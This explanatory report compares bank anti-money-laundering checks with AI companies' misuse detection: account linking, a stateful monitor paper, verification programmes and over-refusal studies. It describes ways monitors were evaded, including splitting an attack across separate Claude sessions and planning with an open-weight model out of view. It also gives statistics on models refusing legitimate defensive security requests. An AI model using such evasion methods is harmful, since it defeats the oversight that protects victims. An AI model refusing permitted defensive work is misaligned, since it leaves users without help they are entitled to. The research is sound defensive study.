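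The group ran a program that split the work into separate technical tasks, gave them to different Claude sessions and collected the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, a real job that involves many of the same steps. A reviewer who opened one session would therefore have seen something like the repair firm's account, in which both the business and its work seemed plausible.

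The activity lasted long enough, and at a large enough scale, to trigger detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no human tester could do by hand. Claude also received far more data than it returned as text. Anthropic took this as confirmation that Claude was sorting through stolen information, since a person who wanted advice would have received longer explanations. The investigators estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

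During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the data. The company does not explain how it linked the accounts, but says it is developing new techniques for investigating such operations. Like most bank monitoring, the detection came partly after the fact, since some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

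### What gives linked accounts away

Anthropic has published more about how it links accounts in cases of illicit distillation, in which a competitor secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as thousands of honest customers might, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

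Anthropic linked the accounts using the kinds of evidence a bank would recognize. It compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and other technical details of the requests. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, one of the three companies, accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their own services.

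Each account can have very little activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Moonshot, another of the three, passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many people who use an AI assistant at work send in a morning.

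Shared technical details can mislead an AI company just as a shared address can mislead a bank. Much of this traffic came through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to people Anthropic doesn't serve. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two accounts with the same connection may therefore belong to the same reseller but be used by different people.

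Banning accounts one by one doesn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It can also ask the holder of a suspicious account to prove their identity, a check that banks make before opening an account.

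### A monitor that compares accounts by content

If every account has its own connection and payment card, the main clue left is what the accounts ask for. Anthropic already had a tool for grouping conversations by content, called Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. Clio uses an AI model to summarise conversations without private details, then groups similar summaries so that staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. But regrouping every past conversation whenever a new request arrives would be too slow to stop misuse as it happens.

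Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a faster version for this purpose. Theirs is a stateful monitor, meaning one that keeps evidence from earlier requests, sessions or accounts and judges them together. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary misuse monitor reads the request and the conversation around it, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
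2. Another program turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts on similar subjects usually land close together.
3. The system compares this position with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from any account. The request joins the clusters it is close to, or starts a new one if it is close to none.
4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score. A single high score, or several moderate ones from different sessions, can trigger a closer look.
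5. In those few cases, a language model reads the new request beside the most suspicious ones in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

The third step accounts for most of the time savings. If a company has 50,000 earlier conversations in 500 clusters, the system makes 500 comparisons for each new request instead of 50,000. In the tests, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than they would with an ordinary monitor.

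The fourth step is where weak signals add up. Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses a request only if it scores 0.80 or more. The cluster gets a closer look when its three highest scores total more than 1.30, provided that at least three earlier requests scored above 0.25. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers set theirs by trial on separate data.) Four accounts then send related requests:

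| Request from | Score | Three highest scores together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 0.30 | | Allowed |
| Account 2 | 0.45 | | Allowed |
| Account 3 | 0.40 | 1.15 | Allowed |
| Account 4 | 0.50 | 1.35 | The language model reads the cluster |

None of the four requests scores near 0.80, so a monitor that judged them separately would allow them all. The stateful monitor keeps something like the running total that banks use to detect structuring, but it adds up estimates of suspicion instead of dollars. A hundred students on a cybersecurity course might send similar questions from a hundred accounts in the same week, and their scores would add up too.

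The language model in the last step has to distinguish the students from the attackers. Brown and colleagues instruct it to treat a pattern across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions software flaws or security exercises. They also warn in the instructions that their policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work.

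### How much the monitor caught

To test the monitor, the researchers had one AI model split hacking exercises into pieces and give each piece to a separate AI agent, as if the agents belonged to different users. They showed the monitor only the agents' conversations. In a first test, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every task that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several.

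The main comparison used 50 of these divided tasks, hidden among harmless conversations that were mostly records of AI agents doing programming and web tasks. It was repeated five times with different harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
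| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

Recall here is the share of whole tasks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. A task split into many pieces therefore gives the monitor many chances, which helps explain why even the standard monitor did fairly well.

The stateful monitor was better in both settings. With looser settings and 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it reached 85% recall while flagging 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same recall. It also caught tasks about 30% earlier.

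Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap is roughly ten percentage points in both settings and the false-positive rates differ. It does show that recall falls as harmless traffic grows. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so results in real use could be worse.

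The harm to honest users would also grow. In the paper's example of 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 harmless conversations. At a service with ten million conversations a day, it would mean about 147,000. Because the harmless traffic came mainly from ordinary programming and web tasks, the tests are weak evidence of how the monitor would treat the students.

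Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that pieces of one task could end up in neighbouring clusters if their wording differed enough, which delayed the closer look, so the researchers let a request belong to several clusters at once. The testers also found that doubtful requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and ranks the rest.

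The researchers were surprised that the monitor also caught people who were trying to talk the assistant out of its safeguards (jailbreaking) rather than dividing up a task. These people tend to reuse what nearly worked, even after they change accounts, so several versions of the same attempt end up in one cluster. But Brown and colleagues say that someone who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

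### Where the trail ends

The dealer gains nothing from his seven accounts unless the $5,900 reaches him, and a bank records who paid whom, how much and when at every step. He can break the chain by withdrawing cash, but then he has to explain the cash again. A detective who gets the records from all three banks can rebuild the whole loop years later.

A user can copy an AI system's answers into a document and combine them where the company can't see. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the work was divided by an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. That model was outside the monitor's view, and so was the plan, the most incriminating part of the work. The open-weight model solved none of ten hard exercises on its own, but more than a third when it could pass pieces to a stronger model.

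An operator can also split the pieces among different companies. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps in which AI characters posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote the conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. Any single exchange with Claude looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the payments. The company that supplied the pictures presumably saw even less.

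Better monitoring at one company may also send people to another. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's newest public model but found it too well guarded. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model. According to Anthropic, they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

An open-weight model may have no company monitoring its use. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity skills by mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Linking accounts therefore helps most with tasks that need the best models, and it may help with any particular task for only a few months.

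### What AI companies tell one another

Some of the missing evidence is in other companies' records, as it is for banks. The main channel for sharing it is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that it covers:

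- weaknesses in AI models, including jailbreaks
- threats, which can include details of possible attackers and technical signs of their activity
- model abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in developing biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving their misuse monitors. Section 314(b) similarly limits what a bank can do with another bank's information. But the Forum's public examples are mostly about methods, whereas a bank that uses section 314(b) usually wants to know about a particular customer. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum gives no figures on how often its members exchange information about particular customers, so we can't compare that with FinCEN's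 65,480 reports.

Companies do share details of particular cases. Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating-app studio was using their models, and has passed technical signs of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In April 2026, Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank FDD, says they were doing so through the Forum.

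Just Security is less encouraging, and says that American companies are not working together to stop distillation because they fear that doing so would break antitrust law. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. So the companies seem to share some evidence but decide separately what to do about it.

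A law sets out what information banks may share and protects them when they share it. A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would give AI companies something similar for a list of serious risks, including distillation by China and help with biological or cyber weapons. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to deal with those risks. The Just Security article supports the bill and was written by people whose organisation advised the bill's sponsors. It points out that the bill would also cover smaller developers, none of which belong to the Forum. At present, an account holder banned by all six Forum members can apply to a smaller developer that has had no warning through the Forum.

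## Stated purposes that do not match behaviour

The dealer marked the last payment in his loop "loan repayment". The bank knows who he is and can test this claim by asking to see the loan agreement. Users of AI assistants also make claims, for instance that they are nurses or that a client has hired them to test its security, but an AI company often has only their word.

### What the customer tells the bank

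Customer due diligence starts with identity, which the bank checks against official documents. The bank then asks what the customer does for a living, where the money will come from and how much activity to expect. Later it compares the account with those answers, and a mismatch can take several forms:

- **The purpose is implausible from the start.** A car wash with one site asks for an account that can receive transfers from a dozen countries. No money has moved yet, so the analyst relies on knowing how car washes earn their living.
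- **The purpose changes when the bank asks about it.** The dealer calls the $5,900 a loan repayment. When an analyst asks for the agreement, he says the money is rent for a pressure washer.
- **The customer's behaviour contradicts the purpose.** A man opens an account for his salary, and the money arrives as cash at machines in three cities.

Each of these can be innocent. The car wash may be about to sell cleaning equipment abroad. Friends lend each other money without paperwork, and a bookkeeper may describe a payment differently from the owner. The man with the salary account may repair and sell old motorbikes at weekends.

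Contradictions between a customer's stated purpose and behaviour are usually the strongest evidence, because the customer has to move the money to use it, and the movement stays on record. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) gives examples from banks' reports. In one, a travel agency in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, had no payroll and was funded almost entirely by cash deposits, which totalled more than $150,000. In another, a student and the owner of a produce company spent nearly $30,000 with a supplier of thermal binoculars and night-vision equipment. A farmer might want night vision to keep animals off a crop, but a student's reason for buying it is less obvious.

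### Testing an explanation

Suppose the bank asks the dealer why his monthly cash has risen from $12,000 to $27,000, and he says he opened a second site in January. The analyst can ask for the lease, check whether it started before the deposits rose, and look up the address. The analyst can also check the account's card payments, which have stayed at $18,000 a month. If the new site attracts similar customers, card payments should have grown in the same proportion as cash, to about $40,500.

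The dealer may reply that the new site has no card machine. That could be true, so the analyst asks for the water bill, because a car wash uses water however customers pay. The bill is also better evidence than a lease between the dealer and a friend, because it would be harder for the dealer to arrange.

An owner who is really expanding would have most of these papers without any extra effort, while one who is lying has to invent an answer to each question and keep the answers consistent. But an honest owner with poor records can also fail the test, and a launderer who really does rent a second site can pass much of it. The analyst must also keep the questions routine to avoid tipping off the customer about a report.

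### A missing family tie

Some checks on purpose are much weaker than this. FinCEN's smuggling analysis, published in August 2026, covers 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling that financial institutions filed from 2023 to 2025. Human smuggling includes bringing people into the United States without authorisation and moving or hiding them there. About 97% of the reports came from money services businesses, such as companies that wire cash abroad. In 59% of those businesses' reports (38,683 of 65,238), one reason for filing was that the sender and recipient had no verifiable family connection.

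People send money to friends, landlords, godparents and former neighbours as well as relatives. Relatives may have different surnames, and a clerk has little means of checking whether a sender and recipient are related. Proof that they are would not clear the sender either, because in nearly 7% of the businesses' reports, the customer admitted that the money was meant to help smuggle a friend or relative into the country.

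The 59% is the share of reports that gave the lack of a family tie as a reason for filing, not the share of smuggling payments that went to people outside the family. A business that reports customers for lacking a family tie will file many reports that give that reason. Three businesses filed 86% of these reports, and one of them filed about 43%, so the habits of a few compliance departments could account for much of the figure. FinCEN also notes that many of the businesses used similar language. Two other reasons each appear in exactly 15,706 reports. One is that money went to places outside the customer's usual pattern, and the other is that the customer showed little concern for "product performance penalties, fees, or tax consequences". The second is an odd reason to report somebody for wiring money home, and it may come from standard wording that one business used repeatedly.

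The lack of a verifiable tie is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. Suppose that 59% of smuggling payments and 40% of ordinary transfers lack a verifiable tie. (FinCEN gives no figure for ordinary transfers, so the 40% is invented.) A missing tie then multiplies the odds of smuggling by 59/40, or about 1.5. If one transfer in 1,000 pays for smuggling, a missing tie raises the chance to about 1.5 in 1,000.

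A payment might also show two more signs, each assumed to be five times as common among smuggling payments: the money goes to a town on a migration route, and the customer has never sent money there before. If the three signs are independent, they multiply the odds by about 37 and raise the chance to roughly one in 28, which could justify a closer look. In practice the signs are not independent, since a customer whose friend has just moved to such a town would show all three.

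The number of reports seems to follow real events to some extent. It fell by 62% from 2024 to 2025, when illegal crossings at the southern border also fell sharply. But fewer people on those routes would also mean fewer innocent transfers to the towns along them.

### Who owns the company

When the customer is a company, the bank also needs to know about its beneficial owners. US law defines these as people who own or control at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or who exercise substantial control over it. In the layering example, the dealer's friends ran the letting company and the repair firm. If they took orders from him, he was a beneficial owner of both, even if his name wasn't on any of the paperwork.

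Most US states do not ask who owns a company when it is formed. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2021, therefore required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, which opened a database for the reports in January 2024. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the law let banks consult this information for due diligence if the customer consented. A bank could then have compared what a company told it with what the company had told the government. This would have exposed a liar whose answers differed, but not one who gave both the same false name.

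In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all US companies from reporting their beneficial owners, which cut the number of companies that had to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent, and Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, say the change took legal effect on 14 August. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. FinCEN will delete the information it holds on US persons, which will leave little in the database, because only about 15,000 of the 16.4 million reports it held in March 2026 came from foreign companies.

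Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as the end of a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, writes that banks had hoped the database would help with due diligence. Banks did not yet have access when the rule came, because FinCEN had planned to open the database in five phases and was still on the second, for federal agencies. Three of the six law enforcement agencies in the first phase had already left.

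Banks still ask corporate customers about their owners, but they now have no federal register to check a US company's answer against. FinCEN is rewriting the separate rules under which banks ask, as *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September.

### A nurse, a penetration tester and a novelist

AI companies usually know less than that. An ordinary account may come with an email address and a payment card, but the company learns the user's occupation only if the user mentions it, and the assistant can't check it. In the tests for *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claimed to be the model's developer, and ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all replied that they could not verify this from the conversation alone. An assistant can still compare a user's claim with the rest of the conversation, as three invented cases show.

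A woman says she is an intensive-care nurse and asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative for an elderly patient, which is a routine question for a nurse. She then asks what "IV" means, which makes the claimed role implausible. She may be a first-year student overstating her qualifications, or a patient's daughter who has found that nurses get fuller answers. In either case, she has lied about her role but means no harm. A question about whether a post-mortem would detect the drug would be more worrying, even from a real nurse, because no patient's care depends on the answer.

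A man says he is a penetration tester, someone whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. He wants help with the sign-in page of an online shop. When the assistant asks what his client has allowed him to test, he changes his story and says the work is for a university course. He could be a part-time student who uses client work in his coursework, or a freelancer whose contract forbids him to discuss the client. The assistant can ask which systems are off limits, since a real contract normally sets limits, but he can make up an answer. He also learns from the question what a convincing story should contain, and he can open a new conversation and begin with that story. The dealer can't do this with his bank, because the bank keeps a note of his first story.

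A user says they are writing a novel and wants a scene in which a chemist poisons a rival. They first ask about the characters and dialogue, but later ask for exact quantities, temperatures and suppliers, and stop mentioning the characters. These requests no longer match the stated purpose, because readers can't check the chemistry and the scene works without it. Still, some novelists research far more than they need, and some keep research and drafting in separate conversations. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether this user is one of them, because it can write a tense, convincing scene that contains no usable procedure. That gives a novelist nearly everything they need without helping someone who intends to poison a person.

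### How models react to a claimed role

A model's impression of the user affects what it will answer. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) identified a scale inside a model's calculations that runs from hostile to benign user intent. The user's position on this scale predicted whether the model would refuse. Shifting the position changed the refusal rate for the same request, while changing unrelated traits of the user did not. Moving the user towards benign intent did not eliminate refusals, so the content of the request also mattered.

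Claiming a good purpose does not necessarily help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

| Requests | Without a claim of authorisation | With a claim |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 11.6% refused | 21.8% refused |
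| Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 28.7% refused | 50.0% refused |

Students who said they were on the defending team, or taking part in an approved competition, were refused almost twice as often. They may have said so more often when the request was delicate, which would explain part of the gap. But removing the claim while keeping the task reduced refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused some of them. Answers that were too general to be useful also counted as refusals. The sample is also small, since the averages imply that only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorisation.

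Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with people who try to trick them. The second reaction would be reasonable if attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders do. The claim would then be a red flag, just as a customer who volunteers a long explanation for a deposit may worry a bank clerk. The competition data can't show whether they do, because it contains no attackers who pretended to be students.

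Researchers also have to decide how much a stated purpose should count. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals in biology, sets five conditions for a request that a model should refuse. One is that the request has no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing. That condition makes the test cases clear, but in real use anyone can add such framing in a sentence.

### Proving the claim in advance

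Some AI companies now check the user's role before the conversation starts. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets access.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a team fix a flaw also help an attacker use it. Approved applicants get looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, sets out three tiers:

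| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, background checks, tighter account security |
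| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |

Like the analyst with the water bill, Anthropic prefers evidence the applicant does not control. It asks for links to public registers and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

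The penetration tester in the example would have trouble getting access. As an individual, he can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. If he registers a company, it needs either recognised proof, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw, or all of the following: a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. He would then need separate approval to work for clients. These rules make a fake testing firm hard to set up, but they also exclude honest beginners.

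OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to The Stack, Blue gives security teams the company's main models with some restrictions removed, while Red adds models built for security work and allows offensive testing. OpenAI accepts individual applicants aged 18 or over, and permits work only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that such programmes favour large firms over the volunteers who maintain much of the software those firms rely on. The volunteers can't pay for heavy compliance work, yet they will have to deal with the flaws that other people's tools find. This objection applies less to Anthropic's lowest tier, whose intended users explicitly include open-source maintainers, than to the higher tiers, which individuals can't join.

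Biology programmes are stricter about who can apply. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The company verifies the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and can ask for more documents at any time. The research purpose must also be consistent with the institution's mission, which makes this the closest match to a bank's customer profile. A request to study a respiratory virus would fit a vaccine institute's mission but would raise questions if it came from a dental practice. Approved organisations must report any misuse within 24 hours. Independent researchers, who have no institution to compare the purpose with, can't apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a related programme, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers with beneficial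 aims.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Another approach is to avoid guessing at motives. In August 2025 OpenAI described safe completions, a training method it used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to either answer or refuse a request, and the choice depended heavily on what the user seemed to want. The new method rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits, based on what the answer would enable. If asked about a dangerous chemical, the model might explain how the chemical harms the body and how to store it, but not how to make it. OpenAI reported that the change made answers both safer and more helpful, especially on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses.

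This is attractive when anybody can claim to be a nurse, because the real nurse, the student and the liar all get the same answer, and a better story doesn't change it. The limits can also depend on the subject. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules of the classifier that screens biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. The new rules let more harmless questions through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model. Banks have no such middle option, because they can't offer a partly safe version of a payment.

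A limited answer can mislead if the assistant doesn't say it is limited. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, uses "partial compliance" to mean a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't mention what it leaves out. A safety officer who relied on such a reply might not realise that something was missing.

A single limit for everyone also has to be strict enough for the worst user. Security teams sometimes need a working exploit to prove a flaw is real, but no wording makes it safe to give one to a stranger. Who receives an answer partly determines what it enables, which is why OpenAI also runs Daybreak.

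The main objection is that some harm does not show in any single answer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports on scientists who hid their location and the purpose of their work. Their individual requests could look legitimate, and Anthropic acted on the pattern. A credential might not have helped, because someone can truthfully claim to be a biologist and still hide what the work is for.

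Judging what all of a system's answers would enable together, as a defender of safe completions could propose, works fairly well for dangerous knowledge, where the pieces add up to a capability, but less well for deception. Claude's role-play for the dating-app studio did harm only because the users did not know that the characters were artificial, and the answers themselves could not show that. OpenAI still considers motive. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports that the company trained its newest security model, available only to vetted users, to be more cautious about what the user intends.

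## How many alerts are right

A bank asks for a customer's lease or water bill only after an alert, and most alerts never become suspicious activity reports (SARs). Surveys show roughly how many do, and government figures show how some of those reports are used, but neither shows how many alerts were right. Tests of AI misuse monitors measure errors directly, but the researchers running them don't know how rare harmful conversations are in real use.

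### Sixteen million alerts at 19 banks

The fullest public figures on US bank alerts come from a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 member banks, each with at least about $50 billion in assets. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). At the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries about their SARs, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

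If each suspicious activity report (SAR) came from a single alert, about 4% of alerts led to a report. If 4% of those reports led to an inquiry, there were about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts.

This is only an illustration, because a median is the middle bank's figure and multiplying it by a total for all the banks can mislead. Suppose three banks have inquiry rates of 2%, 4% and 10%. The median is 4%, but if the third bank files most of the reports, the overall rate is much closer to 10%. Banks that keep these records may also differ from banks that don't. Several alerts can go into one SAR, and some SARs begin with a cashier's suspicion rather than an alert. The institute lobbies for large banks, and it presented the survey as help in reforming an "outdated and misaligned" system.

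Inquiries are also a rough measure of usefulness, since a detective can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Other estimates are similarly low, though they measure immediate usefulness. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Former senior police officials interviewed for a 2019 study put immediate use at 1–2%. Neither estimate includes reports that help a case years later.

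The 19 banks also rated about 2.36 million of their customers as high-risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement made inquiries about 0.3% of them.

### Results by type of banking

EY (2018), an accountancy and consulting firm, asked compliance leaders at banks in Europe and the Middle East what became of their alerts. The averages varied widely by type of business:

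| Type of banking | Led to a SAR | Worth investigating, but no SAR | Data error | Closed at first review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 14% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 75.7% |
| Corporate | 6% | 10% | 15% | 69% |
| Wealth management | 1% | 14% | 0.3% | 84.7% |
| Markets | 0.2% | 6.2% | 9% | 84.6% |

The share of false alerts depends on whether a bank counts those in the middle columns, which passed first review but did not lead to a SAR. For a retail bank, the share is 86% if every alert without a SAR counts as false, and about 77% if only data errors and alerts closed at first review do. For wealth management, the shares are 99% and 85%.

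Monitoring worked worst in the markets business, where banks trade shares, bonds and currencies. EY found that a system there commonly went a year without one alert that led to a SAR. This is probably because a trading desk moves large, irregular sums every day, so a rule that looks for unusual amounts has little to compare them with, whereas a car wash has a normal level of cash.

Judging by its percentages, the survey had about 19 respondents, so some of the averages in the table may come from only three or four firms.

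Redhead's interviewees estimated that banks report 50–60% of the cases that front-office staff raise, compared with 2–10% of software alerts. A cashier has usually met the customer and considered the obvious innocent explanations before telling anyone. But the higher reporting rate doesn't show how many launderers the cashier served without noticing.

### Where the "95% false positives" figure comes from

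Articles about bank monitoring often state that 95% of alerts are false. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* puts the figure at over 95% and cites a report by Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives an average of 90–95%. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software company's blog, gives the same average and attributes it to the accountancy firm PwC.

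Redhead's own range of 70–95% draws on publications by PwC (2010), EY and Bain (both 2018), and McKinsey (2020). Furst may have had the PwC report in mind. If so, a figure that people still quote is about 16 years old. Bain & Company's *How Banks Can Excel in Financial Crimes Compliance* says only that the rate sometimes exceeds 90% "in our experience", and gives no count of alerts. All four are consulting firms that sell advice to banks, so they have some reason to emphasise waste.

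The 95% figure is still plausible for many banks. The people Redhead interviewed most often put false positives at 80–90%, and the Bank Policy Institute's totals imply that about 96% of alerts did not lead to a SAR. This evidence supports the claim that most alerts from conventional software don't lead to a SAR, but it doesn't establish 95% as a measured average for the industry.

Newer figures are hard to find. EY (2024) dropped its earlier question about how many alerts prove useful. It concluded that effectiveness "is not improving significantly" and that fixed rules still dominate, although 43% of institutions use machine learning to detect laundering.

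### What happens to the reports

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The best figures on how agencies use SARs and currency transaction reports (CTRs) come from IRS Criminal Investigation, which opened 2,792 investigations that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The 11.7% that originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing therefore come to about 327 investigations, and the 88.6% that had a filing on the main subject to about 2,474. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* breaks down the 11.7% further. Of the 327, about 292 began with a SAR, 30 with a CTR, and 5 with a form that shops and other businesses file when a customer pays them more than $10,000 in cash. (These numbers assume that both IRS publications count investigations in the same way.)

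Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, used FinCEN's percentages to argue that the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't work. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and wants to end the Act. The 28.7 million covers all types of report. The 275 needs correcting because the IRS had not yet published its total number of investigations, so Anthony used an estimate of 2,631 based on earlier years. The calculation also seems to include only cases that began with a SAR, although the article says they began with any type of report. The corrected figure is about 327, or one investigation for every 88,000 reports instead of one for every 104,000, which hardly affects Anthony's argument.

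### Starting a case and helping one

FinCEN emphasises the 88.6% and Anthony the 11.7%, and both figures can be right because they measure different things. When the detective on the drugs case searches for the car wash owner's name and finds the bank's SAR, the report helps her case but did not start it. An agency that counted cases as the IRS does would include this case only in the larger figure.

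Anthony thinks this distinction undermines the law. The usual argument for making banks report their customers is that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. If most reports become useful only after the police have noticed a crime, Anthony argues, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. One difficulty is that the detective would first have to know which bank to ask, and she learns that from the SAR.

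The 88.6% probably overstates how much the filings help. A restaurant owner under investigation for tax evasion is likely to have CTRs because restaurants take cash. In 66.8% of the new IRS investigations, the main subject had at least one CTR. A fair test would compare that share with the share among similar business owners who are not under investigation, but FinCEN doesn't provide this comparison. The link is also weaker at the FBI, where the share of active investigations with a connection to SARs or CTRs ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in a programme on organised drug crime.

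A filing can also help in a very minor way, by giving investigators a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony recounts a story from William Fox, a former FinCEN director, who was delighted to hear that the FBI was using his agency's data. When he asked what for, he was told it was a good place to find those details.

But the number of cases that reports start is a poor measure of their quality, because it depends heavily on how many investigators there are. The IRS branch has roughly 2,000 special agents. Even if every one of its 2,792 investigations had begun with a different SAR, fewer than one SAR in 1,700 would have started an investigation. The count also leaves out other agencies. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to these reports in fiscal 2025, but FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

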